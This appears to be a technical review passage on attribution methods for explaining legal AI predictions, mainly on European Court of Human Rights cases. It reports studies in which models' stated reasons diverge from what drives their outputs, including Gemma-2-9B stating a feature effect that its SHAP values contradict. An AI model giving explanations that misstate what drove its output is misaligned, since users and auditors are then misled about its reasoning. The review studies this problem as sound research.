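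IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [ ∂f / ∂x<sub>i</sub> at b + α(x − b) ] dα

Here *f* is the model's output, such as its score for "violation", and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, and the token scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025) use 20 steps in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

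A newer method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the model on the original text and again with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-sequence markers. For each operation in the network, they calculate how the change in its output follows from the actual changes in its inputs, then trace the total change back to individual tokens. They tested seven methods on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning questions, none of them legal, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. On ten of the sets, removing the tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest reduced the probability of the model's response fastest.

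Attention weights take less extra computation, since the model already computes them. Each layer of a language model updates a token's representation with a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Parcalabescu and Frank note that researchers have disputed since at least 2019 whether a high weight means that a token is important. One problem is that a weight measures how much a vector counts in the average, but not what the vector contains, and a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Another is that, after the first layer, the vector at "2008" also contains information from the surrounding words.

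Methods can also alter the attention weights instead of reading them directly as measures of importance. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set the weights for one part of the text to zero in a single layer and estimated the effect on the output. They scored each method by how far the model's probability fell when they removed the parts that the method ranked highest. On school maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, this shortcut scored 107, while their method of deleting parts of the text scored 231.

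A learned mask searches for the most important passages directly. Namazov and colleagues used a method of this kind, MaRC, on ECtHR cases. It gives each token a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends the token with a blank:

masked token *i* = λ<sub>i</sub> × token *i* + (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>) × blank

It then adjusts all the λs to minimise:

− log p(answer | kept text) + log p(answer | discarded text) + penalties for long or scattered selections

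The first two terms favour text that supports the answer by itself and whose removal weakens support for the answer. MaRC originally searched for text that supported the correct label. Namazov and colleagues replaced the correct label with the model's own prediction, since the correct label is unknown when a model is in use. The change also matters for faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong prediction has to show what led to it.

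### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The aims built into MaRC are also the two usual checks on a rationale, whichever method selected it:

sufficiency = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without rationale)

Under these formulas, a good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The facts that the Article 6 model cites, F2 and F4, score 0.25 on both measures, because the probability is 0.65 whether the model is given only these two facts or only the other four. The two highest-scoring facts on the map, F2 and F5, do better, with a sufficiency of 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of 0.30. The NGO's name therefore accounts for more of this prediction than the date of the final judgment.

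Namazov and colleagues rescale both scores by the total effect of the text, D, which is the probability with the full text minus the probability with a blank one. They also reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better for both:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / D

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / D

In the example, D is 0.45, so the cited facts score 0.44 and 0.56 on the two measures, and F2 and F5 score 0.67 on both. A rationale containing the whole case would score a perfect 1 on both, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly.

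### When the provider hides the probabilities

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values don't need access to the model's weights, but they need its probabilities. Parcalabescu and Frank noted in 2023 that commercial providers often withhold these. Integrated gradients, DeltaTrace, attention weights and learned masks also need access to the model's internals, so a lawyer cannot use them on a closed model.

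Asking the model how confident it is is a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on 100 film reviews. It gave round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, which often stayed the same when they deleted a word. As a result, the occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained before answering, and for 54.5% when it answered before explaining.

Asking the model which parts mattered takes even less computation, but the evidence for it is weak. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's own word scores did about as well as LIME's on faithfulness tests, but they suspected that the tests could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, partly because of the rounding. Wei and colleagues, who had access to real probabilities, found a large gap. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 89 to 107 when asked to rank the parts of its own input and reasoning, while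 deletion scored 231.

A better option is to run each version of the case many times and count the verdicts. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions of the Article 6 case is about four or five percentage points. That would probably be enough to detect the NGO's effect of 12.5 points, but detecting the adjournments' effect of 2.5 points would take about 1,000 runs per version.

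### The difficulties of legal text

Legal documents are long, and an attribution map cannot cover text that the model never received. For the classifier that El Kacemi and colleagues used, the map would be blank in the middle of a long case. For models that read the whole document, greater length mainly means more computation.

Researchers also have to choose whether to score words, sentences or paragraphs. Gradient-based methods naturally score tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the tokens depend on the model's vocabulary. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) applied integrated gradients to four versions of BERT and found that most of the differences between them came from how they split words. One version splits "punitive" into "pun" and "itive", so the legal term has no single score. Small units can also produce fragments that mean nothing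 to a lawyer, such as "stated that, based", which is among the passages Namazov and colleagues extracted. Whole paragraphs are readable, but a high score for a paragraph does not show which of its facts mattered.

Adding token scores up to paragraph scores also requires choosing whether to keep their signs. If a paragraph contains one phrase that scores 0.10 and another that scores −0.10, Liang and colleagues add the signed scores and get zero, the paragraph's net effect. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a method that ignores the signs, which gives 0.20, and then divides by the square root of the paragraph's length so that long paragraphs do not score highest just because they are long. A paragraph that sets out both sides' arguments could look irrelevant by the first method and important by the second.

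Judgments also repeat facts. If a seventh paragraph restated the four-year wait, deleting either mention alone would not change the output, and both would get an occlusion score of zero. Shapley values would give each mention 0.0875, half of F2's original score. This is more informative, but each mention would rank below the NGO and the region, although the wait matters as much as before. Scoring the two paragraphs as one unit would solve the problem, but someone would first have to notice the repetition.

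Finally, deletion can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training. Without F1, "the first hearing came four years later" no longer has a starting point, and the model may react to the gap rather than to the loss of the date. One remedy, which Walker and Ewetz include in their tests, is to have another language model fill the gap. But if that model replaces the two adjournments with a request for more time to find a lawyer, the text still describes a delay by the applicant, so the score no longer compares the adjournments with no delay by the applicant. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because a point halfway between the embedding of "four" and a blank does not correspond to any word.

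### Influence that passes through the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a fact can affect the verdict directly or by changing the reasoning. The two effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured can be written as formulas. If *x* is the case without the NGO, *x*<sub>h</sub> is the case with it, and *c* and *c*<sub>h</sub> are the reasoning that the model writes for each, then:

direct effect = p(answer | x<sub>h</sub>, c) − p(answer | x, c)

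indirect effect = p(answer | x, c<sub>h</sub>) − p(answer | x, c)

Whether the direct effect or the effect through the reasoning is larger depends on the model, the task and the input. In the small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, a hint that gave the answer in the question's metadata influenced the model's answer mostly directly, while black squares marking the right option influenced it mostly through the reasoning.

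An attribution map computed with the reasoning held fixed therefore measures something different from one computed over the whole process. The scores in the table above apply if the Article 6 model answers without reasoning first, or if it writes new reasoning for each version of the case. Suppose instead that a researcher deletes the NGO but leaves the original reasoning in place. That reasoning already covers the four-year wait at length, so the probability might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88. The NGO would then score 0.02 instead of 0.125, and a lawyer might wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

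Rerunning the whole process captures both routes but is expensive, because the model has to write new reasoning every time. Walker and Ewetz offer a cheaper approximation, which traces influence back through the reasoning that the model has already written. They first calculate how much each sentence draws on every earlier sentence, as shares that add up to 1, and then combine the shares:

total influence of fact *j* on sentence *t* = A<sub>tj</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>ti</sub> × (total influence of *j* on *i*)

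A<sub>ti</sub> is the share that sentence *t* draws directly from an earlier sentence *i* of the reasoning, and A<sub>tj</sub> is the share it draws directly from fact *j*. Suppose the verdict draws 0.2 from F2 and 0.8 from one sentence of reasoning, which draws equally on F2 and F5. The direct map assigns 0.2 to F2 and 0 to F5, while the combined map assigns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 to F2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to F5.

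Walker and Ewetz applied this to five attribution methods and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, fact-listing and multi-step questions. In all 80 comparisons in the main paper, the combined map was better than the direct one at identifying text whose removal made the answer less likely, with average gains of 11% to 16%. The method sets negative scores to zero, which is a drawback for law because a fact that counts against the verdict, such as the applicant's adjournments, would disappear from the map.

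*Tokengeist* (2026) found a similar benefit in long conversations with AI agents. When the true source was two steps back, one-step attribution gave it any score in less than 20% of cases, while step-by-step tracing did so in more than 50%.

The method from Wei and colleagues separates the influence of the prompt from that of the model's earlier reasoning. It deletes each part of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn, and measures the effect on every later step. In their tests on maths, science and logic questions, the prompt strongly influenced the first steps, then its influence faded and rose again in the second half of the reasoning. If legal reasoning follows this pattern, facts in the prompt can keep influencing a model directly well after it has begun to argue from its own text.

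The two methods that need less compute explain the text the lawyer has in front of them. They do not show what the model would have written without the NGO, which requires the model to generate new reasoning. Rerunning the whole process is also the only option for a model such as GPT-5.4, whose chain of thought OpenAI withholds.

### Why methods disagree

Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. For F1, the model loses 0.05 without the date, while a fair share of the credit is 0.025. Methods also use different scales. The NGO's effect is 0.125 as a difference in probability but about 0.15 as a difference in log-probability, which DeltaTrace uses.

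In practice, though, the methods disagree more than this. Huang and colleagues found that occlusion, LIME and ChatGPT's own scores differed greatly, although all three did about equally well on tests of faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz compared methods on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and calculated what fraction of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share of the score. With direct maps of Qwen 3 8B, the fraction was 58% for integrated gradients and 23% for sentence deletion. With Llama 3 8B, the order reversed, to 16% and 26%. Even two methods that delete sentences in the same way produced different maps for Llama 3 8B. Measuring the drop in the probability of the model's actual words gave 26%, while measuring the change in its predictions over the whole vocabulary gave 44%.

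Faithfulness tests do not settle which map is right, because they can favour methods that resemble them. Huang and colleagues point out that occlusion is bound to do well on a test that deletes the single highest-scoring word. In the ECtHR study by Namazov and colleagues, MaRC scored best on normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are close to what it optimises. Attention weights did no better than random scores on those two measures, but the passages they selected gave the most accurate classifications when used as the model's only input.

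## What attribution maps have shown about legal models

Researchers who compute attribution maps for legal models usually compare them with what lawyers consider important, not with the model's stated reasoning. Most of this work concerns small classifiers such as LEGAL-BERT, which don't generate explanations. One recent study covers generative models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it also measures only how the case text affects the verdict. These comparisons can show whether a model relies on legally relevant facts only if the map correctly identifies what the model relies on, which is doubtful for some common methods.

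### Maps and the paragraphs that judges cite

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT on ECtHR cases and checked whether the paragraphs that most influenced it were the ones the judges refer to in the ruling, called "silver" rationales. They made attribution maps with two methods. For integrated gradients, they added up the token scores in each paragraph. Contrastive explanation aims to explain why the model chose one outcome over a particular alternative, such as "claimed but not violated" over "violated". It masks a paragraph and measures the change only in the part of the model's internal representation that separates those two outcomes.

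The researchers then calculated rank correlations between the scores and the rationales. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. These are the Spearman coefficients, with random scores for comparison:

| Outcome of the claim | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanation | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
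| Claimed, but no violation | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Not claimed | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Across both types of coefficient, the absolute correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094, and the highest was not statistically significant. The correlations were just as weak for Longformer, which reads longer texts, so LEGAL-BERT's short input limit does not explain the result.

A weak correlation has at least two possible explanations. The model may rely on facts the judges did not cite, such as the region in the Article 6 example. Or it may rely on the facts they cited, and the map may fail to show it. Correlation with the rationales cannot distinguish these explanations, because it does not measure whether the map reflects what the model relies on.

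The rationales are an imperfect standard too. Judges may cite a paragraph only to reject the argument that rests on it, and lawyers do not always agree on which facts matter. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues that found low agreement on rationales, both between experts and models and among the experts. Even a perfect map of a good model might therefore match one lawyer's choices poorly.

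In one case, a father complained about proceedings over contact with his daughter, and the Court found a breach of his right to family life but not of his right to a fair trial. The model correctly predicted that the fair-trial claim would fail. Contrastive explanation gave the highest score to a paragraph in which a court dismissed the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. That paragraph fits the prediction, and the judges cited it. But the second-ranked paragraph described the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers read as favouring the father. They read the top paragraph for integrated gradients the same way. All three paragraphs are relevant to the dispute, so the maps might look plausible to a lawyer, but two of the three do not help to explain why the claim would fail. These readings are open to dispute, and Namazov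 and colleagues point out that no legal expert took part in them.

### Removing a legal concept from the model

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used concept erasure, which does not depend on a map of the text. It alters the model's internal representation of a case so that a simple linear classifier can no longer tell whether a given concept is present. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should get worse. They erased 27 concepts, one at a time, using cases that legal experts had annotated. Twenty concern Article 6, and the rest are types of legal argument, such as whether an interference with a right had a legitimate purpose.

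None of the erasures changed the outcome predictions significantly. One of the erased concepts was "reasonable time", the issue in the Article 6 example. Before the erasure, a classifier could detect this concept with 75% accuracy, and afterwards it did no better than always giving the more common answer (66%). The model's F-score went from 0.35 to 0.36 for violations and from 0.39 to 0.37 for failed claims. This suggests that the model was not using the concept, at least in a form that a linear classifier can detect. It could still have used the dates in the text, or a more complicated representation of delay that the erasure did not remove.

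The largest drop the paper reports is 0.26, when the F-score for failed claims fell from 0.39 to 0.13. This drop probably comes from comparing scores across two datasets, not from erasure. The paper gives only one set of scores for the unaltered model, and these match the results for the Article 6 cases. The 0.13 comes from the other dataset, where the F-score was 0.13 after five of the seven erasures. Within the Article 6 test cases, the largest drop was 0.16, in the F-score for violations, after the researchers erased the concept of a fair chance to examine witnesses.

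These results have two other weaknesses. The reported accuracies suggest that each test set had only about 20 to 30 cases, so even a large change could be due to chance. For many concepts, the classifier did no better than guessing even before the erasure, so there may have been little to remove. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model uses legal concepts, but does not rule out that it does.

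### Do the maps describe the model?

Namazov and colleagues tested the maps against both the model and a lawyer's judgement. They used LEGAL-BERT on 3,146 cases from their corrected ECtHR dataset, half with a violation and half without. The model's F-score was 0.77. They compared eight ways of selecting passages, plus random selection.

Two of the eight methods, MaRC and ISR, produce passages directly. MaRC is the learned mask described earlier. For each case, ISR tries several existing scoring methods and passage lengths, then keeps the passage whose removal changes the model's prediction most. Namazov and colleagues adapted ISR to select several passages per case, each at least five tokens long, because one short phrase can rarely justify a legal decision.

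The table gives the results for six of the eight methods. Higher is better in every column except the last.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F-score with only the passages | F-score without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
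| Attention weights scaled by gradients | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

On the two faithfulness measures, integrated gradients did about as well as marking the text at random. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used integrated gradients, as one of their two methods, on a version of LEGAL-BERT. If the method did as badly there, its scores would not correlate with the judges' citations even if the model relied on exactly the paragraphs they cited. The studies used different data and units of text, and a method that is poor at picking short passages might be better at ranking whole paragraphs. Still, the near-zero correlations that Staliūnaitė and colleagues found for integrated gradients are weak evidence about what the model relied on.

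MaRC did far better on both, as expected from its design. It marked an average of about 520 tokens per case, compared with about 570 for ISR, so the amount of text selected does not explain its lead over ISR.

The methods rank differently in the other two columns. MaRC's passages alone gave an F-score of 0.58, for example, compared with 0.73 for attention weights. Namazov and colleagues explain that sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the model's confidence, while the F-score depends only on which label it gives. A passage can lower the model's confidence considerably without changing the label, or change the label with only a slight shift in confidence.

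A further test, ROAR (remove and retrain), produced yet another ranking. It removes the same share of tokens for each method, which controls for length, then retrains the classifier on the remaining text and measures how much its performance drops. Attention weights did best, and ISR did better than MaRC. However, retraining produces a new model, so ROAR shows which words contain useful information, not necessarily which words the original model used. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are more relevant to what drove a particular prediction, but they test the model on heavily masked text that it may not handle normally.

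### An expert's view of the selected passages

Namazov and colleagues then asked whether the passages would make sense to a lawyer. They took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8, the right to private and family life. One legal expert, who knew the article and the outcome, read the facts and marked the passages that supported that outcome. Another expert saw only the passages selected by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines using twelve pilot decisions.

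ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were unreadable fragments. More than half of the 25 passages ISR marked in *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, contained a paragraph number with a few words around it, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". The expert called them "random words". Other fragments stopped just before the important fact.

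The human expert instead marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the events in order. This gave 91 passages over the ten cases, compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC. The human passages were also shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), and the paper describes them as far more sufficient.

The result was similar in an earlier round on five other cases, where experts judged each passage separately. They found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 gave any support to the outcome. The researchers later dropped this test because a single passage gives so little information on its own.

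The paper's conclusion is that models' reasons for predicting violations "differ substantially" from those of legal experts. The expert's ratings do not quite establish this. They show that the passages are a poor explanation for a lawyer, but an unreadable fragment can still come from the right part of the text. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, for example, MaRC's fragments mentioned several hearings that the court had adjourned because the defendant was absent, which is clearly relevant to how long the case took. If the method had expanded each fragment to a full sentence, the expert might have judged some of the cases more favourably, without any change in the model.

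The sample is also very small. One person judged ten cases for each method, and all ten ended in a violation, so the ratings don't show how the methods explain a prediction of no violation. Namazov and colleagues say a larger study was too expensive, with the expert work running to thousands of euros.

To see whether a language model could do this work more cheaply, they gave the same 30 sets of passages to Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B. They measured agreement with the expert by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The best result was 0.40, for Llama's judgements of sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). No model exceeded 0.29 on whether the passages supported a violation, and Gemma scored −0.23 when given no examples.

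The models sometimes agreed with one another much more than with the expert. When given examples with polished explanations, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with the expert. Agreement among automatic judges is therefore not good evidence that a lawyer would agree with them. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may do better.

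### Combinations of phrases in generative models

A map with one score for each phrase cannot show how phrases work together. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing a generative model's verdict into "interactions" between phrases. They tested two general-purpose models with 14 billion parameters each (a Qwen model and a version of DeepSeek-R1) and two legal models (SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese).

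The method starts with ten phrases from a case and runs the model on all 1,024 versions of the text that result from masking some of them. For each version it records the log-odds of the verdict. It then explains these scores with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction has an effect only when all of its phrases are present, and an OR interaction has an effect when at least one is. For two phrases, the AND effect is:

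AND effect of *i* and *j* = v(both) − v(only *i*) − v(only *j*) + v(neither)

Here v is the part of the model's score that the method assigns to AND interactions. In the Article 6 example, using probabilities instead of log-odds, the two dates add 0.075 together, but their separate effects total only 0.025, so their AND effect is 0.05. Shapley values split this 0.05 equally between the two dates, which hides that it comes from their combination. OR interactions help with repeated facts. If two paragraphs report the same four-year wait, one OR interaction worth 0.175 describes their effect.

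A score can be divided between AND and OR interactions in many ways, and the method searches for the division with the smallest total strength. The resulting formula reproduces the model's score for every masked version of the text. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence of faithfulness, but it is weaker than it seems because the formula has enough adjustable terms to reproduce any set of 1,024 scores. Their better evidence is that only about 0.5% of the possible interactions had a noticeable effect. A short list of interactions can therefore summarise how the model responds to masking, but this doesn't show that the model computes its verdict that way.

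To decide which interactions were legally sound, 16 legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases into three groups. Relevant phrases directly support the verdict, irrelevant phrases do not, and forbidden phrases should play no part, usually because they describe what someone else did. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The strength of an OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the share of the relevant ones counts as reliable. The overall measure is:

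reliable share = total strength of reliable effects ÷ total strength of all effects

Strength here means size regardless of sign. The tests used 100 cases from each of five legal datasets, including ECtHR cases and Chinese criminal judgments. Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions were unsound, even where the verdict was correct. In the individual cases they show, the reliable share ranged from 31.9% to 87.1%.

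In one case, two men attack a third. Andy chases him with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then kills him with a shovel. SaulLM correctly gives "assault" as the verdict for Andy. Some of the largest effects come from phrases about Andy, such as "slightly injured" (0.47) and "bit" (0.33), but phrases about Bob have larger ones. "With a shovel" adds 0.93 and "death" subtracts 1.04. The reliable share is 41.5%. A lawyer who saw only the correct verdict and a sensible explanation would not know that the other defendant's weapon had also affected the model's output.

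The reliable share can make a model look worse than it is, however, because it counts effects that cancel out. "With a shovel" and "death" contribute 1.97 to the total strength in this case, but together they change the score by only −0.11. By the paper's measure, cancellation removed more than 60% of the total strength in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 98% for Qwen on the ECtHR cases. The finding that over half of the interactions are unsound therefore doesn't show that over half of the support for a verdict comes from bad grounds. Still, small changes to the facts could upset the balance and change the score a good deal.

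The measure can also make a model look better than it is. In another example, two men rob Andy at knifepoint as he walks home from work. SaulLM outputs "robbery" if Andy is a judge, lawyer or policeman, but not if he is a programmer. If he is a volunteer, it outputs "not mentioned". The victim's job is irrelevant to whether this was a robbery, yet the reliable share is above 80% for both the judge and the volunteer. One reason is that the measure counts any AND interaction containing a relevant phrase as reliable, even if it also contains an irrelevant one. For example, it counts a combination of Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", whose effect falls from 0.22 to 0.06 when the judge becomes a volunteer. Changing the occupation and rerunning the model reveals the problem more clearly than the reliable share does.

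People can also disagree about whether a phrase is relevant. In a case about a fight, the experts classed "dissatisfaction" and "anger" as irrelevant to assault because they are not the direct reason for the verdict. A criminal lawyer might reply that a defendant's state of mind can matter to intent or provocation. Chen and colleagues chose simple, uncontroversial cases to limit such disputes, so their results may not apply to harder cases.

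They also found that most of the strength came from interactions among only a few phrases, which they say challenges the belief that language models reason in long chains. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their score measures how likely the verdict's words are given the case, not what happens when a model first writes out its reasoning. The earlier experiments on hints showed that a fact can also influence a verdict through that written reasoning.

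### Training can change a map without changing the predictions

Models that perform similarly can have very different maps. Belew applied integrated gradients to four versions of BERT whose F-scores on CaseHOLD were between 0.62 and 0.69. The average total of the token scores ranged from −3.53 for the general-purpose version to −0.05 for one trained only on legal text. These totals also depend on how each model responds to the blank baseline, so raw scores are not comparable across models.

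Further training can also make a single model's maps less faithful. El Kacemi and colleagues tested this with a method meant to reduce social bias in LEGAL-BERT. Psychologists have found that people stereotype groups by warmth and competence. During training, the researchers added a penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of 38 pairs of opposites related to these traits. They trained the model with and without the penalty, using five random seeds, to predict which articles applicants said the state had breached.

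The penalty had no clear effect on accuracy or fairness. The average F-score fell from 0.670 to 0.656, which is within the normal variation between seeds. The average gap between groups in how often the model predicted a breach rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. The gender result is not very informative, because the researchers identified the groups by keywords and only 69 of the 1,000 test cases contained none of the gender words.

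The maps did change. For the 5% of tokens with the highest estimated Shapley values, the average sufficiency score rose from 0.128 to 0.170 with the penalty, which means these tokens explained the predictions less well. This happened with all five seeds. With integrated gradients, the score also rose, from 0.126 to 0.195. Comprehensiveness stayed about the same.

When the researchers paired the same words at random, the sufficiency score worsened by a similar amount, from 0.123 to 0.162, and accuracy and fairness again stayed the same. The cause therefore seems to be the type of penalty rather than the content of the word pairs. Because the test masks 95% of what the model reads, it is unclear whether the model came to rely on more of the text or only became more sensitive to masking.

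The Shapley estimates were also rough, because they used 128 masked versions of each case, while the rule that Parcalabescu and Frank follow would require 1,025 for a text of 512 tokens. Even without the penalty, keeping the top 10% of tokens preserved the predictions hardly better than keeping the top 1%, so most of the highly ranked tokens added little. The agreement with integrated gradients, which does not use random samples, makes it less likely that the rough estimates caused the deterioration.

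El Kacemi and colleagues contrast their result with a study of ECtHR cases by Brandl and colleagues, in which several methods of reducing bias left a similar sufficiency measure almost unchanged. The effect depends on how engineers retrain the model, so a faithfulness score obtained before retraining may no longer hold afterwards. A change in the maps also cannot show whether a model has become fairer. An auditor who looked only at the maps would have seen a consistent change and might have concluded that retraining had affected the model's bias, although the gaps between groups had not changed.

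## Matching the content of stated reasoning to the attribution map

The most direct way to compare stated reasoning with an attribution map is to check whether the reasoning mentions the facts with the highest attribution scores. Calculating the overlap is easy, but deciding which facts each sentence of the reasoning relies on is hard, especially in law. Most of the evidence comes from outside law, in areas such as lending and product databases.

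### The procedure

The comparison has four steps:

1. Split the reasoning into separate claims.
2. Link each claim to the facts it relies on.
3. Rank the facts by attribution score.
4. Compare the cited facts with the ranking.

In the Article 6 case, the reasoning makes two claims, which link to F2 (the four-year wait for a hearing) and F4 (the final judgment in 2019). The three facts with the highest Shapley values are F2, F5 (the NGO) and F6 (the region). Two simple measures count the matches:

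precision = cited facts in the map's top *k* ÷ all cited facts

recall = cited facts in the map's top *k* ÷ *k*

With *k* = 3, only F2 matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. When a model cites exactly *k* facts, precision and recall are equal, and researchers call this value top-*k* overlap. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) uses top-*k* overlap with *k* = 4, because explanations of credit decisions usually give only a few main reasons.

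The choice of *k* can change the result a lot. With *k* = 4, F4 enters the top group and precision rises from 1/2 to 1. Another measure avoids the cut-off:

share of positive influence cited = positive scores of the cited facts ÷ positive scores of all facts

When the scores are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, F2 scores 0.35, F4 scores 0.10, and the positive scores total 0.95. The reasoning cites F2 and F4, which together make up 0.45 of that 0.95, or about 47%.

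These figures mean little without something to compare them with:

| Facts cited | Precision (*k* = 3) | Recall (*k* = 3) | Share of positive influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 and F4 (the model's reasoning) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 47% |
| Two facts at random (average) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 33% |
| F2 and F5 (the best possible pair) | 1 | 2/3 | 63% |

The model's reasoning scores no better on precision and recall than two facts picked at random. It does somewhat better on share of influence, where the most any two facts could score is 63%, so its result should be judged against that figure rather than 100%. The same limit applies to real models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) studied credit-risk models with 17 features and found that the top five carried 67.4% of the total attribution and that it took eight to reach 80%. A short explanation can therefore name the strongest reasons correctly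 and still leave out much of what influenced the prediction.

If the model also ranks its reasons, a rank correlation can compare the two orders. Kendall's tau does this by taking every pair of facts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the Article 6 model ranks all six facts as F2, F4, F1, F3, F5, F6. Nine pairs are in the same order as on the map and six are not, so τ is weakly positive at 0.2, even though the model put the NGO and the region last. A rank correlation among only the facts that the reasoning cites cannot detect omissions. Here those facts are F2 and F4, and τ is 1 because F2 also outranks F4 on the map.

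The match also depends heavily on which attribution map is used. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* concludes that SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and LIME placed the same features near the top but in a different order. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

### Linking claims to facts

Models rarely repeat the input word for word. If the Article 6 model wrote that "the courts took over a decade", a program that looks for shared words would not match this to F1 or F4. The wording also changes from run to run. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the three features that had most influenced a choice of financial advisor. When the researchers repeated the question, the text changed in 93% of positions if the models could use their own words, and in 24% if they had to choose from a fixed list of names.

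A fixed list works for a form with 18 fields, but the facts of a court case have no standard names. The nearest equivalents are paragraph numbers and quotations. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, asked models for up to five pieces of evidence with verbatim quotations, which a program can find in the text. CC-SHAP does not require this matching because it compares the inputs that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) treats such comparisons as complementary to measures of what an explanation mentions.

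In law, quotations do not solve the added problem that statutes are abstract and case facts are concrete, a contrast that Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. In one of their examples, the Convention prohibits "inhuman or degrading treatment", and the facts describe a toilet 40 centimetres from the nearest bed. Connecting the two takes legal judgement, so a second language model used to link them may supply a connection that the first model never made.

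Small decisions about links can also change the score. "The applicant waited four years" arguably relies on F1, the date of the lawsuit, as well as F2. Adding F1 to the cited facts lowers precision from 1/2 to 1/3 but raises the share of influence from 47% to 53%. Automatic judges also make mistakes. The one Zaman and Srivastava used was often wrong about whether a text mentioned a hint, and spotting a hint is easier than tracing a legal argument to its facts.

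A claim can be linked to the right passage and still be false. One explanation in the statute study described four named people as participants in an assault, when they were relatives of the victim. It would get full credit for overlap because it points to the right passage. Another explanation consisted only of the claim that the events were "a special case" of the prohibition on torture. It cites no facts, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

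### Facts that count against the outcome

If the Article 6 model added that the applicant had asked for two adjournments (F3) but that the courts' own delays were much longer, its reasoning would be more complete. However, precision would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, because F3 is not among the top three positive facts.

The remedy is to score supporting and opposing claims separately. Claims that a fact supports the outcome should match positive attribution scores, and claims that it counts against the outcome should match negative ones. This requires recording each claim's direction as well as its subject.

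*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares the stated direction of a feature's effect with its SHAP values in three small open models that predicted whether borrowers would repay. All three models' answers linked a higher debt-to-income ratio to a lower chance of repayment. The SHAP values agreed for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment, contrary to its stated reasoning. The researchers asked about each feature in general, without showing the model a loan, so the answers are closer to general claims about credit risk than to explanations of particular predictions. The paper also discusses only two features in detail.

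### Legal rules that the input does not contain

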